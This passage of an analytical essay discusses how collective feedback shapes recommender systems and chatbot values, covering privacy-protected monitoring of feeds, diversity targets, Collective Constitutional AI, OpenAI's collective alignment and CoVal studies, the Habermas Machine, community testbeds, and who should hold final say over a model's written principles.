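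Asking for consent first can make the result even more fragile, because few people may agree. If 4% of A's supporters and 5% of B's supporters consent, that difference of one percentage point is enough to reverse the result and give B a narrow majority in the pool.

A developer can partly correct for uneven opt-outs by giving more weight to the remaining users in underrepresented groups. If older people opt out twice as often as younger people, for example, the older people who stay can count for more. This works only if those who stay resemble those who left, which the developer can't easily check because it has promised not to use the missing data. Paying a representative panel for feedback avoids some of the difficulty, but then the developer no longer learns from how its users actually behave.

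Consent changes little in the video service example. Everyone agreed to the terms, and anyone who withdraws consent still sees a feed trained on other people's clicks. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues conclude more generally that a person acting alone cannot effectively withhold her data or protect herself from what a platform does with other people's data.

### Looking at everyone's feeds together

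Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues therefore argue for a "collective perspective". An independent body would continuously observe what platforms know about a large, representative group of people and what content those people receive. It would then look for patterns linking the two.

They imagine a service with only one user, Jane. It could hardly polarise or discriminate against her, because there would be nobody to compare her with. The same holds for homogenisation, which requires more than one person. Observers also need data on both what a platform showed and who saw it. A public archive of advertisements shows which ones appeared, but not whether the platform showed a job advertisement mainly to men. Observers also need to keep watching, because algorithms change and some trends take years to develop.

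Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues don't think platforms should do this alone, because their commercial interests conflict with those of users and the public. A public agency, a regulated private body or a cooperative run by users could hold the data instead. Besides regulators, academic researchers and journalists could have access, which would let them uncover harms that are still legal. This would go beyond Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which relies on researchers to propose a project and request data for it.

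Such close observation could itself threaten people's privacy, so the proposal relies on statistical protection. In one method, each person's phone tosses a virtual coin before reporting whether they saw a video defending a particular minority view last week. On heads, the phone reports the truth, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. If the true share is 30%, about 40% of reports will be "yes", with 15% coming from truthful reports and 25% from random ones. An analyst who knows the method can work back to 30%, but can't tell whether any one person's "yes" was true.

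The noise makes large samples necessary. With 10,000 people, the estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point, so a 5% fall in a year in the share of people who saw the minority view, from 30% to 28.5%, could easily be missed. With a million people, the typical error would be about a tenth of a point and the fall would be obvious. Repeated reports also weaken the protection, because an analyst who received a freshly randomised answer from the same phone every week could eventually average out the noise. Long-term monitoring would need stronger safeguards, or different people each time.

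This proposal fits the example better than any of the laws do, because it makes the decline visible. But it would reveal only correlations, and a fall in variety might have another cause, such as the closure of several newspapers. The observers would also need an experiment to show that the recommender was the cause, for instance one in which a randomly chosen group kept an older version of the feed. They would then have to decide whether the lost variety was worth keeping, since some of it may have been false claims.

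### Should a state set targets for diversity?

One objection is that governments should not decide how varied people's opinions ought to be. To set a target, officials would have to list the views that count and choose a share for each. They could leave out views they disliked, or require a platform to promote a false claim for the sake of balance. China's rules show how a government with power over recommendations may use it to favour its own values.

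In the United States, such a target would also face constitutional limits. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". It treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression when they reflect the platform's own standards. But it expressly left open whether this covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. A recommender trained purely on pooled clicks may be such a feed, so it is uncertain how much protection it has.

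The objection is much weaker against a duty to measure and publish. A government can require companies to report how unemployment differs between their regions without telling them whom to hire, and it could require a platform to report changes in collective diversity without setting a correct level. Most of Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues' proposals are of this kind, but they also suggest that laws could require platforms to flag, demote or block content that reflects harmful personalisation, with civil or even criminal penalties. If "harmful" came to include "not diverse enough", the penalties would in effect set a target for diversity.

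Measuring variety isn't entirely neutral either. If an agency sorted every political video into left or right, a feed with equal numbers of each would get a perfect score, even if it had dropped every view that fits neither side. Publishing privacy-protected totals would reduce this problem by letting newspapers, universities and political groups apply their own categories. If variety had fallen by most of those measures, the finding would be harder to dismiss as the government's opinion.

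## Who should decide what a shared model values?

A law can make a company report how its system affects people, but someone still has to choose what the system should value. Company staff make most of that choice for the leading chatbots. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) speaks as an Anthropic employee who helped write the constitution for its chatbot, Claude.

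Several projects have tried to give the public a say in the decision. They all propose stating a model's values in a document that people can read and dispute, rather than letting them emerge from usage data. If a chatbot trained only on raters' choices always gives both sides of the debate about assisted dying, a critic can't easily tell whether the raters wanted this or the aggregation rule produced it. But if the developer's document contains an instruction to give both sides, the critic can quote it and propose a different one.

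*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a public reference point that people can criticise and help to improve.

A document changes a model only if training uses it. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a language model picks which of two answers better fits a principle from the document, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These picks replace human comparisons in the part of training that makes the chatbot less harmful. People still supply the comparisons that make it helpful, so the document replaces only some of the pooled feedback.

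### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the project together and made it public in 2023. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

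The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each person had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding any. The researchers provided 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful content and rules that could not be implemented through training.

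Software then divided the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. It scored each statement as follows:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose everyone in the larger group and 65% of the smaller one agree with statement P, while 86% of each group agree with statement Q. P has slightly more support overall (88%), but it scores 0.65 while Q scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only Q would enter the constitution. Like bridging on Community Notes, this rule favours approval from both sides.

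The researchers chose a cut-off that gave 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, so that they could compare the two documents fairly. About half of the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

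Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did almost equally well on tests of language and maths, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

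On questions from opinion polls, however, the public's model matched the views of every US political group less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, probably due to the principles about impartiality. A model that follows the public's rules can therefore resemble the public less, since people may not want a chatbot to share their opinions.

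The comparison is good evidence that changing the constitution changed the model, but it doesn't measure how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely models follow individual principles.

Huang and colleagues also found little polarisation. On a typical statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. They suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But few people would object to a respectful chatbot, and people still disagree when principles conflict. The public's constitution favours both balanced information about all sides of an issue and answers that don't encourage people to harm themselves. On assisted dying, one person might put balance first and another the avoidance of harm. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, so the hardest choices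 about values still emerged from training.

### What OpenAI asked and what it declined

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, to judge particular answers instead of abstract principles. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices.

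The participants ranked answers rather than reviewing the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings. These agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already trained on human preference data, so it might have agreed with people even without the Spec. Having the model rank the answers again without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed to the agreement.

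OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated system to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated system missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted change concerned the guidance on political content, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the work.

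OpenAI did not adopt looser rules on erotica or on political content tailored to particular audiences. Its reviewers considered dangers that someone ranking single answers might overlook, such as mass political manipulation. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

In January 2026, OpenAI published a dataset that says more about people's reasons. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe how the participants in the same study rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the data held about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. To score a chatbot's answer, the researchers gave each criterion a weight:

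weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

Only the person who added a criterion rated it, so one person who gives their own criterion a 10 counts as much as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5. If half the raters give a criterion +10 and the other half give it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if nobody cared about it.

The researchers also released a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion to avoid moral or religious commentary and another to explain the Islamic context. The short list includes neither, but it does require the answer to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

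In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, and both versions did about equally well. The criteria therefore partly reflect people's preferences, but they predict any one person's choice poorly. *CoVal* reports no resulting changes to the Model Spec.

### Letting people respond to one another

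People who vote on statements or rank answers have little chance to persuade one another. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine gives them a limited chance to do so. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

In a typical session, five people each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predictions using a voting rule and showed the group the most promising drafts. The participants ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised statement.

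Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The researchers also compared the meaning of the statements with what each person had written, and found that the minority's criticisms influenced the revised statements more than expected from the minority's share of the group.

Suppose four people support a tax on sugary drinks and a fifth opposes it because it would cost poor families most. A revised statement might support the tax on condition that the money goes back to those families. This addresses the fifth person's objection while keeping the tax. She might accept the statement because she has changed her mind, or because it is the best she can expect when the other four disagree with her.

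More agreement means that opinions in the group have become less varied, which isn't necessarily a success, because the experiments can't show whether the lost disagreement was worth keeping. If thousands of groups used the same machine, what it tends to emphasise could also push opinions in all of them in the same direction. Giving extra weight to a minority's criticism protects people who speak up in a group, but it can't help people the organisers never invited.

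### Working with communities that already have rules

Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, propose that developers work with online communities instead of recruiting strangers. These would be groups of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of people with a shared identity and established norms, such as Wikipedia's editors. Members would help test and correct a model as research partners.

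Developers would start with the rules and guides that a community has already written, so members would not have to explain their values again. Members would then discuss the model's outputs where they normally debate their rules. As they learned what the model did well and badly, they would revise both their guides and their standards for judging it.

Zent and colleagues imagine a forum for people with mental health problems whose moderation software removes too many posts. The members can't agree on which topics are harmful, but after discussion they decide to put warnings on posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harm now. That distinction wouldn't appear in a log of removed posts or in an average of the members' votes on each topic.

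Most of the paper's examples, including this one, are hypothetical, but a real one comes from Dutch Wikipedia. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers worked with the site's editors to build an AI model of article quality. "Quality" has no fixed definition, so the editors had to work out what they meant by it while the researchers built the model. According to Halfaker and colleagues, the community's ideas shape the model, which in turn reshapes those ideas. Zent and colleagues cite the project as a case in which labelling articles led members to revise their guidelines.

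This is a feedback loop, but the editors could see and discuss the changes. If they accept a new definition after debating it, their values have changed by choice rather than drifted. A single case study can't show how often communities manage this, or whether editors gradually come to favour the aspects of quality that are easiest for software to recognise.

Zent and colleagues note that moderators and active members may dominate a discussion while people who only read go unheard, and that an open process can attract people who want to sabotage it. Communities also need the right to refuse. In 2025, members of Reddit's r/changemyview learned that researchers had run an unauthorised experiment there with AI-generated comments.

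The proposal suits a tool for one community better than it suits a general chatbot. Zent and colleagues don't count ChatGPT's users as a community, because sharing a service doesn't give people shared norms or goals. They also leave open how a developer could combine the conflicting wishes of many communities in one large model.

### Can a small panel represent everyone?

A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share that holds a view to within about three percentage points, even in a population of hundreds of millions. Biased selection is a bigger problem than sample size. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, and Huang and colleagues recruited only Americans who already knew about generative AI. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would make the estimates more precise, but they would still describe only people who met those requirements.

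The size of a panel matters when it needs to represent small groups. If a religious community makes up 0.5% of a chatbot's users, a panel of 1,000 will include about five of its members, too few to show what the community thinks. A developer could recruit more of them, but would first have to decide which groups deserve this treatment.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. The scoring method protects minorities more than this suggests, but only those that the software detects as groups. Suppose 5% of the people in each of the two detected groups strongly oppose a statement on religious grounds and everyone else agrees with it. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and easily enters the constitution.

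A developer could at least preserve a record of such objections by publishing the statements it left out, with the votes and reasons on each side, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. Huang and colleagues released anonymised votes, and OpenAI released the full list of criteria along with the short one. Publication lets an outvoted group challenge the result and lets other developers use a different aggregation rule, though it doesn't change what the chatbot tells people.

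### Who has the final say?

A company can consult the public and still decide everything itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models.

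Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn’t in the Room*, objects that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI without political accountability, and argues that governance has to be representative, transparent and accountable. By this standard, OpenAI's study was fairly transparent and somewhat representative, but it gave participants no way to hold the company to their answers.

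A company has reasons to keep a veto. A panel might support a rule that harms a minority, or overlook a danger that only the company's security staff know about. The company may also be legally responsible for what its product does. These reasons justify letting the company refuse some proposals, provided that it explains each refusal, but not letting it also choose the participants, the questions and the method of interpreting the answers.

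An independent body could take over some of those decisions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The proposal concerns how fast AI should develop, but an assembly could also consider what a chatbot should value. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Companies would not have to follow the conclusions of an assembly or a campaign unless a law or contract required them to.

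Independent audits could check whether a company keeps its published promises. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October revision, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

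Such assessors could test how a model handles conflicts between its principles and publish the results. But Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators can't fully reassure outsiders if the companies engage them and set the limits they apply. An audit against the Model Spec would also show only whether the model follows the rules, not whether the rules are well chosen.

### Could a written document freeze values?

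A written constitution can protect a model from gradual drift because users' clicks and ratings can't change it. It could also preserve mistakes for the same reason. In 1950, many countries treated homosexuality as a crime, and a constitution written there then might have required a chatbot to do the same. Later users could not have changed that rule through their ratings.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec substantially since first publishing it in 2024, so it shows little sign of becoming static. The greater risk may be that the company changes it whenever it likes, including parts that the public helped to write. Consulting the public on a fixed schedule, and publicly explaining every change made between consultations, would address both risks.

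However, repeated consultation can bring back the feedback loop. By the second round, many participants will have used the chatbot for months, and some may have adopted its values. If they then endorse the document, the developer could mistake the chatbot's influence for independent approval. Acemoglu and colleagues' result about slow updating suggests leaving enough time between revisions.

Developers could also compare regular users with people who rarely use chatbots, and ask everyone for their views before showing them any model's answers. OpenAI's participants could rank only answers written by models, although they could explain in their own words what they wanted.

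Another possibility is to have several models with different values, so that no single document has to suit everyone. OpenAI suggests that future work could define multiple defaults. Competing companies could go further, because a dissatisfied user could leave without persuading a panel or a company. But people have a real choice only if the models differ on the questions that matter to them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a narrow range of values across 21 models, so switching would probably not help many people.
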